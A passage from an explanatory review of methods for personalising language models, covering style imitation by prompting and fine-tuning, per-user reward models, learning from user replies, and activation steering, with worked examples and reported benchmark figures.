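| GPT-4o with examples | 42.5% | 76.5% | 21% | 25.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet with examples | 74% | 86.5% | 43.5% | 53.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet with TICL | 79.5% | 91.5% | 54.5% | 57% |

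A score of 50% against the author's real writing would mean that the judge could not tell the imitation from the original. DITTO scored well below that. Claude 3 Sonnet reached or passed 50% in three of four cases, but it is suspicious when an imitation beats the original, as it was in PersonalBench. The judge's five reference texts came from the same set as the examples in the prompt, so a model that borrowed from those examples would look more like the author than an entirely new text would. Cho and colleagues also kept only the ten authors in each collection whom the judge recognised most reliably.

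The comparison also varies both the method and the model, since the prompted models, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are much stronger than the fine-tuned Mistral 7B. By this judge's ratings, prompting a strong model worked better for someone with seven texts than fine-tuning a weak one. The comparison didn't test whether fine-tuning the strong model would have worked even better, but the studies of authors' books come closer to answering that.

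### Adapters that rewrite AI text

Many people would rather have help with a draft than have a model write one from scratch. *Small Is Enough* (Chakravorty, 2026) describes InMyStyle, a system that rewrites an AI-edited paragraph towards the user's own style. It runs entirely on the user's computer, and it needs no instruction because its adapter has learned only this task.

Training such an adapter requires pairs of AI-edited and original paragraphs, which few people have. InMyStyle creates these pairs by having three small models each paraphrase every paragraph the user has written, and it sometimes adds stock AI phrases or small errors to the paraphrases. The adapter then learns to turn each paraphrase back into the original.

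Chakravorty tested this on one person's scientific writing, using 487 usable paragraphs from about 36 papers. The paragraphs were around 290 words each, or roughly 140,000 words in total, far more than DITTO's seven texts. Chakravorty made 1,242 training pairs from 414 of the paragraphs and used the other 73 for testing. Training on a laptop's graphics processor took from 10 minutes for a model with half a billion parameters to 68 minutes for one with seven billion.

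The rewrites kept the meaning and removed many stock phrases. Five current language models rated how AI-written each text seemed on a scale from 0 to 10. The user's original paragraphs averaged 3.5, the AI paraphrases 6.9 and the InMyStyle rewrites 5.3. But the rewrites did not recover the user's personal style. A classifier trained to separate the user's paragraphs from AI paraphrases gave the rewrites a probability of only 0.51 to 0.53 of being the user's, and larger models did no better. Even a high probability would have been weak evidence of the user's style, because the classifier was not trained on other human authors and might have learned to recognise human writing in general.

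The study had no human raters, and Chakravorty did not compare the adapters with an untrained model or a prompt, so we can't tell how much the personal training contributed. Most of the papers probably also had several authors, so there was less of a single voice to recover. For now, the result supports rewriting as a way to make text less generic, but gives no evidence that it makes text more like the person's own writing.

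An adapter that captures someone's style can keep using it even when they ask for a different one. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?*, a 2026 paper, trained a separate adapter for each user as a benchmark for faithful personalisation. It could use these adapters only in tests without style instructions, because they had fitted the user's past writing too closely to follow such instructions. With an adapter like this, the blunt employee could ask for a warm message to a bereaved colleague and still get a blunt one.

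When each person has only a few texts, another approach is to learn from many authors' texts how to predict an adapter or a steering vector for a new author. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) takes this approach, which the section on activation steering discusses.

### Fine-tuning without changing the weights

Each adapter needs its own training run and storage, and has to be retrained to learn from new writing. In *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026) instead estimate how fine-tuning would have changed the model's logits and apply that change directly. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities.

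The method starts from the model's errors on a text the person has written. Suppose the model gives "Dear" a 70% chance of opening an email, "Hi" 20% and "Hello" 10%, and the person wrote "Hi". The error, or residual, is the correct answer minus the prediction, which gives +0.8 for "Hi", −0.7 for "Dear" and −0.1 for "Hello". Adding these numbers to the logits for the opening of a new email would raise "Hi" to about 50% and lower "Dear" to 39%.

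Not every correction should carry over in full, since a lesson about greetings has little bearing on the middle of a sentence. The change to the logits at position *t* of the new text is therefore a weighted sum over all positions *s* in the old one:

$$\Delta z_t = \eta \sum_{s} M_{t\leftarrow s}\, r_s$$

Here $r_s$ is the residual, η sets the step size, and $M_{t\leftarrow s}$ is how much a correction at *s* should affect *t*. To estimate *M*, the method runs the model on both texts ten times, switching off different random parts of the network each time but the same parts for both texts. If the scores at two positions tend to rise and fall together, the model is using some of the same parts of the network for both, and fine-tuning on one would also have changed the score at the other. The method applies the correction in many small steps and updates the residuals at each step.

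Zhang and colleagues tested the weightless method on three tasks from LaMP, a personalisation benchmark: writing a headline, titling a research paper and paraphrasing a tweet. They scored the results with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap between the generated text and the real one on a scale from 0 to 1. With Qwen3-8B, the weightless method averaged 0.335, supervised fine-tuning 0.321 and a prompt with five examples 0.271. With Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 0.287, 0.259 and 0.198, in the same order. On paper titles, the researchers estimate that the method needed less than 7% of the computation that fine-tuning took to reach similar scores. The method still needs data, and its average with Qwen fell to 0.288 when it had only a quarter of each author's texts.

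These scores show that correcting the model's errors on a person's texts works better than pasting those texts into the prompt, at least for small models and very short outputs. They are weaker evidence about voice, because a title can share words with the real one just by covering the same subject, and one line leaves little room for the habits that make a writer recognisable. Two annotators compared outputs for style and on average preferred the weightless method to fine-tuning in 31 of 50 cases, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. The method also requires switching off parts of the network and reading every logit, which users of a hosted chat service generally can't do.

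### Fine-tuning on authors' books

The best evidence that tuning can capture a voice comes from a study of professional writers' work. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that expert readers usually rejected imitations of famous authors produced by prompting. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors. They cut each book into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe the content of each passage, and trained the copy to write the original passages from these descriptions. Each tuned model then wrote one new passage, and readers compared it with imitations by three trained writers without knowing which was which.

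The table shows how often readers chose the model's passage over the human imitation. The figures for prompting are calculated from the paper's odds ratios and cover three models and 50 authors.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
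| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

Readers preferred the tuned model's style to the human imitations for 29 of the 30 authors. Tuning also removed much of the generic voice. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the tuned ones. Clichés partly explained why experts disliked the prompted text, but this effect disappeared after tuning.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports similar results with 131 lay judges and majority votes. Experts chose the human passage as better written in 82.7% of pairs when the models were only prompted. After fine-tuning, they chose the model's passage in 62.2% of pairs for quality and 81.1% for style. The paper shares its design, its 28 experts and its list of authors with the earlier one, so it is not independent confirmation. It also reports the judges' reasons. Lay judges mostly rewarded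 text that flowed and was easy to follow, while experts discussed the narrator's voice and particular images. Readers who value easy text can prefer a passage because it is less like the author's writing. One lay judge, for example, complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, whose own sentences were famously long.

Both papers compared the models with human imitators rather than the authors themselves, because readers might have recognised a published passage. The tuned model is evidently better at imitation than trained writers who have read 20 excerpts, but this does not show that its text would be as close to the author's own as LUAR requires. The authors' fame also matters, because Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that tuning on authors' books can revive text that a model memorised in pretraining. No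 model has memorised the chatty employee's emails. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked that the test passages did not copy the originals, but a model can draw on its knowledge of an author without copying.

The other large difference is that fine-tuning used far more text, on average 583 times as many tokens as the prompts. The median cost was $81 per author, which covers about three million training tokens at the price the researchers assumed. Authors with more text did not get better imitations, but even the smallest training run used nearly a million tokens, so this finding can't be extended to people with only seven emails.

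Fine-tuning closes much of the gap that prompting leaves for published authors, at least in readers' judgement, but there is no comparable result for private individuals. DITTO's texts lost to the author's own in at least three quarters of comparisons, and InMyStyle did not acquire a recognisable voice from 140,000 words of scientific prose. An office worker's sent folder might hold 3,000 emails of 100 words, or about 400,000 tokens, which is far more than DITTO used but less than half of the smallest book collection. A test with ordinary people would be most useful with this amount of text.

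## Reward models that differ from person to person

Fine-tuning on someone's texts teaches a model how that person writes, but this helps little with answers the person reads but doesn't write. For those, the person's choices between pairs of answers are a better guide. An ordinary reward model would need thousands of choices from each user. Several newer designs need only about 5 to 20, because they first learn from many people how tastes vary and then only have to find where a new user fits in.

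### A weighted sum of shared rewards

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, build each user's reward out of parts that all users share:

$$r_i(x) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\phi_j(x)$$

Each base reward $\phi_j$ scores the answer *x* on one quality, and the weight $w_{ij}$ is how much user *i* cares about that quality. The user prefers *x* to another answer *y* with probability σ(*r*ᵢ(*x*) − *r*ᵢ(*y*)), as in the Bradley–Terry model. A neural network learns the qualities from people's choices, whereas Fradkin and colleagues picked them by hand for the similar choice model they fitted to Arena votes.

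Suppose the base rewards are brevity and warmth. Email A scores 0.9 for brevity and 0.2 for warmth, while email B scores 0.3 and 0.8.

| Whose weights | Brevity, warmth | Reward for A | Reward for B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 1, 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | A |
| User 2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.70 | B |
| Average of the two | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.50 | A |

A service that used the average weights would send email A to both users, and user 2 would get a reward of 0.34 instead of 0.70. With separate weights, each user gets the email they prefer, and the service still trains only one set of base rewards.

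To learn the base rewards, Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the training choices in a table, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. If people's tastes are mixtures of a few basic preferences, singular value decomposition can approximate the table with a short list of numbers for each user and another for each pair. Training starts from these lists, then adjusts the users' weights and the base rewards together to make the observed choices as likely as possible. Doubling every weight and halving every base reward would leave the predictions unchanged, so a penalty on large weights keeps training stable.

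No one has to name the qualities in advance. The researchers had GPT-4 describe each main direction in the learned rewards from the answers at its two extremes, and the descriptions included informal versus formal and concise versus elaborate.

A reward model only scores answers, so the service still needs a way to produce good ones. It can generate several candidates and send the one with the highest personal reward, or use the reward to guide which tokens the language model picks as it writes. Neither method requires a separate language model for each user.

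### Choosing what to ask a new user

When a new user arrives, the service keeps the base rewards fixed and estimates only the user's weights. It shows the user pairs of answers, and some pairs are much more useful than others. For emails A and B, the difference in base rewards, *d*, is (0.6, −0.6), so the choice depends only on how much more the user values brevity than warmth. Users with weights of (1, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.1) would choose A equally often, so the service could not tell them apart however many such questions it asked, but it could by using a pair that differs only in warmth.

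Shenfeld and colleagues keep track of what the service has learned in a matrix:

$$H = cI + \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\,d_s d_s^{\top}$$

Here *s* indexes the comparisons the user has already made, $p_s$ is the predicted chance of choosing the first answer, and *cI* comes from the penalty on large weights. The user next sees the pair with the largest value of $\sqrt{d^{\top}H^{-1}d}$, which measures how uncertain the prediction for that pair is. After several questions about brevity, a pair that differs in warmth therefore tends to score higher. The factor $p_s(1-p_s)$ is largest when $p_s$ is 50%, so a question with a predictable answer adds little information.

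With simulated users, 15 comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. A reward model trained only on one simulated user's choices needed over 500 comparisons.

### Ideal points and latent codes

If a base reward simply measures brevity, a user who gives it a positive weight will prefer a one-word email to a two-line email. Most people who like short emails don't want that. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, use an ideal point instead, an idea that the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed. Answers and users have positions in the same space, and a user prefers whichever answer is closer to their own position:

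$$P_i(x \succ y) = h\big(\lVert f(y)-f(a_i)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(x)-f(a_i)\rVert^2\big), \qquad a_i = \sum_k w_{ik}\,p_k$$

The function *f* maps texts into the space, and *h* is any increasing function that gives 50% when the distances are equal, such as σ. The user's ideal point $a_i$ is a weighted average of a few prototypes $p_k$ shared by all users. If a user's ideal brevity is 0.6, an email at 0.5 is 0.1 away and a one-word reply at 1.0 is 0.4 away, so the model predicts that the user will prefer the email.

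This is closer to a weighted sum than it looks. Expanding the squared distance between an answer at *x* and an ideal point at *a* gives

$$-\lVert x-a\rVert^2 = 2\,a\cdot x - \lVert x\rVert^2 - \lVert a\rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every answer, so it cancels in any comparison. That leaves a penalty on extreme answers, which is the same for everyone, and a weighted sum whose weights come from the ideal point. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), political scientists and psychometricians have long used ideal-point models to represent differing preferences with a few hidden dimensions. To place a new user, PAL keeps the prototypes and *f* fixed and fits only the user's weights on the prototypes.

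Variational preference learning adapts a reward model to individual users without a separate fitting step for each user. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train an encoder, a network that takes a handful of one user's choices and produces a latent code *z*, a list of numbers with no assigned meaning. The reward model uses this code to score an answer *x*, giving *r*(*x*, *z*). During training, the encoder receives some of a user's choices, and the reward model is trained to predict others by the same user. A penalty keeps the codes close to a standard distribution, which makes the encoder less likely to give every user an arbitrary code of their own.

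The encoder produces a mean and a spread for the code. The spread measures how uncertain the estimate is, so the service can choose questions to reduce that uncertainty. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way reached the same performance with half as many of them.

Choices reveal only differences in reward, and Poddar and colleagues also found that the learned rewards had very different scales for different codes, which made it hard to train one system on all of them. They replaced each raw reward with the average probability that the user would prefer the answer to the alternatives. This is the Borda count again, but computed for one person, so it doesn't mix the tastes of different people.

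### Merging separately tuned models

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, put the tailoring into the model itself. They used reinforcement learning to train six versions of Tulu-7B, an open model, each for one preference. The preferences came in three opposing pairs: answers for a schoolchild or for a PhD student, concise or very informative answers, and a friendly or unfriendly style. A user picks one from each pair, and the service averages the weights of the three matching models to get a new model:

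$$\theta = w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2 + w_3\theta_3, \qquad w_1+w_2+w_3=1$$

A model soup averages the parameters of several models, each trained on one preference. With ten pairs of preferences, a developer would need to train only 20 models to cover all 1,024 combinations. Jang and colleagues compared the soup with a single model trained on every combination, with the preferences stated in the prompt. When they added two more styles, sassy and sarcastic, they had to retrain the single model on all 16 combinations, while the soup needed only two new models. With GPT-4 as the judge, the soup then won 59% of the comparisons that had a winner.

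The averaged model generally differs from the one that training on the combined rewards would produce, so only experiments can show whether a particular mixture works. Users also have to state their preferences, because the method doesn't discover them, and they can choose only from preferences for which a developer has already trained a model.

### One policy that protects the worst-off group

Sometimes a service has to give everyone the same policy, for example because it knows nothing about its users. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train such a policy to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst:

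$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[\,r_u(x)\,] - \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

One method starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the model that best predicts their choices. It then refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Finally, it trains a single policy. At each training step, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to increase that group's reward.

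The two emails show how this differs from personalisation. Without the KL penalty, the max-min policy writes email A 42% of the time and email B 58%.

| Policy | Reward to user 1 | Reward to user 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email A for both | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Max-min | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Each user's own favourite | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Max-min raises the worse-off user's reward from 0.34 to 0.55, but it lowers the average, and both users often get the email they like less.

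It also relies on information that choices don't contain. Adding 0.5 to both of user 2's rewards would not change any of that user's choices, but user 1 would then count as worse off under most policies, and the max-min policy would write A 94% of the time. So "worst-off" has no definite meaning until someone decides how to compare one group's rewards with another's.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a single reward must fall short for a group with distinctive preferences, and that their lower bound on the shortfall rises as the group's share of the data shrinks. They also had GPT-4 simulate two groups of users. When the groups were equal in size, one reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, the figures were 72% and 42%, so the model did worse than chance on the smaller group.

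Max-min training gave win rates against the untuned model of 57.5% for the first group and 60% for the second, again with GPT-4 as the judge. Training on a single reward gave 56% and 52% with equal groups, and 55% and 45% when the first group was ten times as large. The researchers learned the groups' rewards from equal numbers of users, so 56% and 52% are the fairer figures to compare with max-min training.

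### Results with simulated users

Most of the evidence for personal rewards comes from users simulated by language models. Shenfeld and colleagues simulated 84 users, each with two traits from seven pairs, such as verbose or concise and formal or informal. They compared three designs by their win rate against the original model's answers, as judged by a language model.

| Design | 5 choices per user | 10 choices | 20 choices |
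|---|---|---|---|
| Reward factorisation | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| Variational preference learning | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

The test suits reward factorisation because each simulated taste combines a few shared traits, as that design assumes. The finding that the encoder stopped improving after ten choices is still useful.

Poddar and colleagues tested variational preference learning on UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores each answer separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. One type of simulated user always chose the more honest answer and another the more helpful one. The researchers removed the pairs on which the two types agreed, so no single reward function could have done much better than 50%. Given a few of a user's choices, a reward model based on Llama 2 7B correctly predicted 76% of that user's other choices, compared with 47% for an ordinary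 reward model. With four types of user and the much smaller GPT-2, the difference was smaller, at 61% compared with 53%. The method still outperformed the ordinary model even when a quarter of the choices it was given were wrong.

### Results with real people

Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers and reported individual results for 25. Each made 15 comparisons that the method had chosen, then 15 more between GPT-4o's normal answer and a personalised one. They preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. Some chose it almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

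This is encouraging because the base rewards came entirely from the simulated users and still worked for real ones. But the volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each personalised answer was also a revision of the normal one, selected from a large pool. A comparison with revisions selected for a different user would have shown how much of the gain came from knowing the person.

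To evaluate personalised soups, 24 crowdworkers judged how well answers matched assigned preferences, which were not necessarily their own. Excluding ties, they preferred the soup in 62.5% of comparisons with a model that was only given the preferences in its prompt. They preferred the single model trained on all the preference combinations to the soup by 56% to 44%, whereas GPT-4's judgements had favoured the soup by 53% to 47%.

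Adding prototypes barely improved PAL's predictions of real choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The model predicted 59.3% of choices with one prototype, which treats everyone alike, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the workers who made the choices had followed strict instructions about what makes a good summary, and the project had kept only those who agreed well enough with its researchers. If that explanation is right, the choices reflected little personal taste, so the result doesn't show whether PAL can predict it.

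### Why more raters are not enough

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was an early attempt to record real disagreement. It collected ratings from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, including samples that matched the British and American populations, and linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. But different people did not judge the same answers, so researchers could not fill in the table of users and pairs that reward factorisation needs. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o play 50 of the participants for each pair, based on their real profiles. For these simulated users, ten choices per user gave a win rate of 80%, compared with 62% for instructions that the real participants had written.

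*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset in which at least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts. The median participant completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The paper argues that collecting more judgements isn't enough if the answers being judged are too alike, as a model's default answers tend to be.

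Suppose some users have a weight of 1 on brevity and others have −1, meaning they dislike it. Under the formula for personal rewards, if two answers differ in brevity by only 0.02, the first type chooses the shorter one 50.5% of the time and the second type 49.5%, so telling the types apart with reasonable confidence would take about 10,000 comparisons. If the answers differ by 0.6, as emails A and B do, the figures are 65% and 35%, and about 11 comparisons are enough.

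Community Alignment used negatively correlated sampling, which makes the candidate answers to a prompt differ more from one another than independent samples would. It found that models learned varied preferences better from these candidates.

### Learning from follow-up messages

People rarely want to answer a questionnaire before they use a chat model, but they do complain when an answer is wrong for them. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on those complaints without building a reward model. After the user replies, they put the reply into the prompt and recompute how likely the same model would have been to write each token of its original answer. The training signal for token $y_t$ is

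$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid \text{prompt, reply, earlier tokens})}{\pi(y_t \mid \text{prompt, earlier tokens})}$$

Suppose a model gave "Dear" a 60% chance of opening an email, and the user replied "Less formal, please". If the model would have given "Dear" only a 15% chance had it seen that reply first, the signal is log(0.15/0.60), or about −1.4, and training makes "Dear" less likely next time. A token whose probability doesn't change gets a signal of zero, which is what happens to most tokens when the user moves on to another subject. The researchers show that, under idealised assumptions, training on this signal amounts to maximising the user's own reward.

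Using the method to train Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a general benchmark, from 49.3% to 51.9%. This shows that people's ordinary replies contain useful feedback. It doesn't show that the method can fit an individual, because the run pooled many people's messages into one model.

The tests of personalisation used simulated users. One preferred concise, casual answers suitable for beginners. After 50 exchanges with this user, the smaller Qwen3-4B beat its original version over 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the preference after 250 exchanges, the model's answers soon reversed too. But the same language model played the user and judged the answers. Real users also give feedback less reliably. The 14,000 conversations came from the roughly 3% of WildChat selected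 for signs of feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method cannot distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to train unsafe behaviour into the model.

### New users, missing tastes and changing tastes

Before a new user has made any choices, the natural starting point is the average of existing users, which brings back the generic voice. The first few choices can also mislead. A user who picks the shorter email twice may have weights on brevity and warmth of (1, 0) or (0.6, 0.4), and a service that settles on (1, 0) will ignore warmth. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier factorised methods for estimating each user's weights in isolation and treating the estimates as exact. It proposes learning a distribution over the weights instead.

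Collecting more of a user's choices doesn't help if the base rewards leave out what that user cares about. Suppose a third user cares only about humour, and the warm emails in the comparisons happen to be funnier. The service will give weight to warmth and send this user warm emails with no jokes. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their small set of qualities may explain why some volunteers were nearly indifferent to the personalised answers. Some versions of the method also require every weight to be zero or more, so they can represent a user who doesn't care about warmth but not one who dislikes it.

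People's tastes also change, but reward factorisation counts old choices as much as new ones. If a user's preferences reverse after 15 comparisons, the estimate still reflects the old preferences until the new choices outweigh the old ones.

Even professional judgements can be hard to predict, as Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*. They used Llama 3.1 8B to predict the exact scores that nine experts in language technology and IT had given business proposals on six criteria. Without information about the expert, the model was right 16% of the time on average, ranging from 2% to 34% across experts. A few examples in the prompt raised the average to 27%, and training an adapter for each expert raised it to 33%.

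The researchers also tried model editing, which makes small, targeted changes to a model's weights. Adding an expert's written criteria to the background information used for the edit lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by up to 13 percentage points. The experts may rely on knowledge they can't put into words. They also wrote the criteria after scoring the proposals, so the criteria may not describe how they had decided.

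About three months later, experts scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The reported shares are all multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight scores. If the result holds more widely, no model could match all of an expert's scores, and 33% is better than it looks. But these one-point changes can't account for all of the model's errors, since 42% of its scores were off by two points or more even after editing.

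## Steering a model's internal activations

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's internal activations as it generates text, to shift the text's style or values. Unlike fine-tuning and model editing, it doesn't change the model's weights. A service could use it to shorten the blunt employee's emails without training a model on them, and could reduce its strength for an email that needs more detail.

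### Finding a direction and adding it

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called an activation. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each list. Steering assumes that some traits, such as formality, correspond at least roughly to directions in the space of these numbers. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested this for 36 writing traits with a common procedure:

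1. Collect paired texts. The model answers the same questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it. An LLM judge removes answers that didn't follow the instructions.
2. Record the activations. At a chosen layer, the researchers average the activations over all the tokens of the answers with the trait, and then over those of the answers without it.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. Both sets answer the same questions, so much of the subject matter cancels. The difference is the steering vector.
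4. Add a multiple of the vector to each token's activation at that layer as the model writes.

In symbols,

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

where *h* is the activation, the bars mark averages, *h*′ is the activation after steering, and α is the strength. A negative α suppresses the trait. If α is too large, the text becomes repetitive or incoherent, so Subbiah and colleagues searched for the strength that expressed each trait most while a judge still rated the text at least 75 out of 100 for coherence.

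Even with this tuning, steering toward some traits hardly produced them or made the text incoherent. Formal tone, informal tone and bullet points were among the ten easiest traits in both models tested, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Rhyme and screenplay format were among the ten hardest. The researchers note that rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines, whereas steering pushes every token the same way. Vectors tuned on short questions often lost their effect when the model had to write an email or a summary.

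A plain average of activations gives every text equal weight, including those that barely show the trait. Song, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Effectively Steer LLM To Follow Preference via Building Confident Directions*, train a classifier on activations from several groups of texts, then average only the activations it confidently assigns to the target group. This steered GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, towards a chosen news topic or emotion more reliably than a plain average did. A stricter confidence threshold sometimes made the results worse, because too few activations remained. The tests covered only topics and emotions, so they don't show whether the method can distinguish individual users.

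### When two directions overlap

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Short emails average (4, 3) and long ones (3, 3), so the brevity vector is their difference, (1, 0). Warm emails average (2.4, 3.8) and cold ones (3, 3), so the warmth vector is (−0.6, 0.8). With α at 1, steering for brevity moves an activation from (3.5, 3) to (4.5, 3).

Both vectors have length 1, and the angle between them is about 127 degrees because warm emails in this invented model also tend to be long. The dot product of a shift with a trait's vector measures how far the shift moves the model towards that trait.

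| What the service adds | Shift | Change in brevity | Change in warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity vector | (1, 0) | +1 | −0.6 |
| Warmth vector | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | +1 |
| Both | (0.4, 0.8) | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Both, after removing the overlap from warmth | (1, 0.8) | +1 | +0.04 |
| 2.5 times both | (1, 2) | +1 | +1 |

Steering for brevity alone makes the email colder because the brevity and warmth vectors are not at right angles. If they were, each would leave the other trait unchanged. Adding both vectors achieves less than half of the intended change in each trait. A standard remedy, orthogonalisation, subtracts from the warmth vector the part that lies along the brevity vector. This restores the full gain in brevity but leaves almost no gain in warmth. Achieving both changes in full requires a shift more than twice as long as either vector, which increases the risk of incoherent text.

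Subbiah and colleagues found similar losses in real models. When they combined two traits, the average expression score fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method. With orthogonalised vectors, the score fell by 29 points in Qwen and 16 in Llama, and coherence averaged only 37 and 56 respectively. Averaging vectors of equal length mostly kept the text coherent but expressed the traits less. With four traits at once, most methods no longer expressed them at all.

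Some pairs of traits combine well. Song and colleagues steered Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B towards helpful and concise replies to people expressing distress, and the replies became shorter and, according to an LLM judge, better. So it may be feasible to steer a model towards a few compatible traits at once, but probably not towards a detailed personal profile made by adding many vectors.

### One steered answer for each value

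*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, January 2026) steers a separate answer for each value, which avoids adding conflicting directions. It starts from 31 values, including security, tradition, fairness, karma and Ubuntu, a southern African ethic of community. A classifier that judges whether one text implies another scores each value's relevance to the question, and VISPA keeps the top six.

For the question about destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from cancer, it picked benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement. The benchmark's list for this question includes property rights and environmental protection, neither of which is among the six.

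A small open model, usually Llama 3 8B, then writes one comment per value. To find each value's direction, VISPA trains a probe, a simple classifier that separates activations of texts supporting the value from those of texts opposing it. It then adds just enough of the direction to the model's activation to bring the probe's probability up to a threshold, or nothing if the activation already meets it. For example, if the probe gives 50% and the threshold is 90%, the score inside σ has to rise from 0 to about 2.2. If one unit of the direction raises the score by 2, VISPA adds 1.1 units.

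A second model, which can be a closed model such as ChatGPT, uses the comments differently for each form of pluralism. For Overton pluralism, it summarises all six comments in one answer. For steerable pluralism, it is given the comment that best fits the requested value as a reference. For distributional pluralism, VISPA merges the answer distributions that the comments support into a single distribution.

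Zheng and colleagues compared VISPA with a plain prompt and with Ethos, which prompts a model to answer as several personas. On VITAL, a benchmark of health questions, VISPA covered an average of 36% of the relevant values across seven main models, while Ethos covered 30% and a plain prompt 27%. Ethos did better than VISPA with both Qwen2.5 models, by 5 and 8 points. The table shows results on the same benchmark with two newer main models. The last four rows give the distance from the actual spread of people's answers, where lower is better.

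| Test | Main model | Plain prompt | Ethos | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton: values covered | Gemma 3 12B | 32% | 36% | 38% |
| Overton: values covered | Qwen3 8B | 23% | 32% | 38% |
| Steerable: moral situations | Gemma 3 12B | 73% | 51% | 63% |
| Steerable: moral situations | Qwen3 8B | 57% | 40% | 59% |
| Steerable: opinion polls | Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 48% | 53% |
| Steerable: opinion polls | Qwen3 8B | 67% | 48% | 57% |
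| Distributional: moral choices | Gemma 3 12B | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Distributional: moral choices | Qwen3 8B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Distributional: global opinion polls | Gemma 3 12B | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Distributional: global opinion polls | Qwen3 8B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

VISPA helps most when one answer has to cover many values. When the user has already stated a perspective, asking the model for that perspective worked better in three of four cases, so VISPA's added complexity is hard to justify there. Two volunteers compared answers to 100 questions, preferring VISPA to Ethos in 55% of cases and rating 30% as ties, but they judged only Overton pluralism.

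Replacing the steering directions with random vectors cut coverage from 36% to 22% with Llama 2 7B as the main model, so the directions clearly matter. Choosing values for each question mattered much less for coverage. Average coverage across six main models was 36.7% with the chosen values, 36.3% with a fixed set of ten, and 34.7% with six random ones. Ethos prompts for personas rather than VISPA's values, so comparing the two methods doesn't show that steering works better than asking a model to comment from each of the same six values.

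### Steering to a stated strength

Users differ in how strongly they hold a value. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can follow these differences, mostly by steering with prompts. One type of prompt tells the model to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something. Another gives the model three short texts from which to infer how strongly a user holds the value.

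To score an answer, a language model ranks it several times against reference texts of known strength. A formula that extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings then places the answer on a scale from −10 to 10. Kim and colleagues chose ranking because direct ratings were unstable. Different models disagreed in 48% of cases about whether a text supported or opposed a value when they rated it, but in only 29% when they ranked it.

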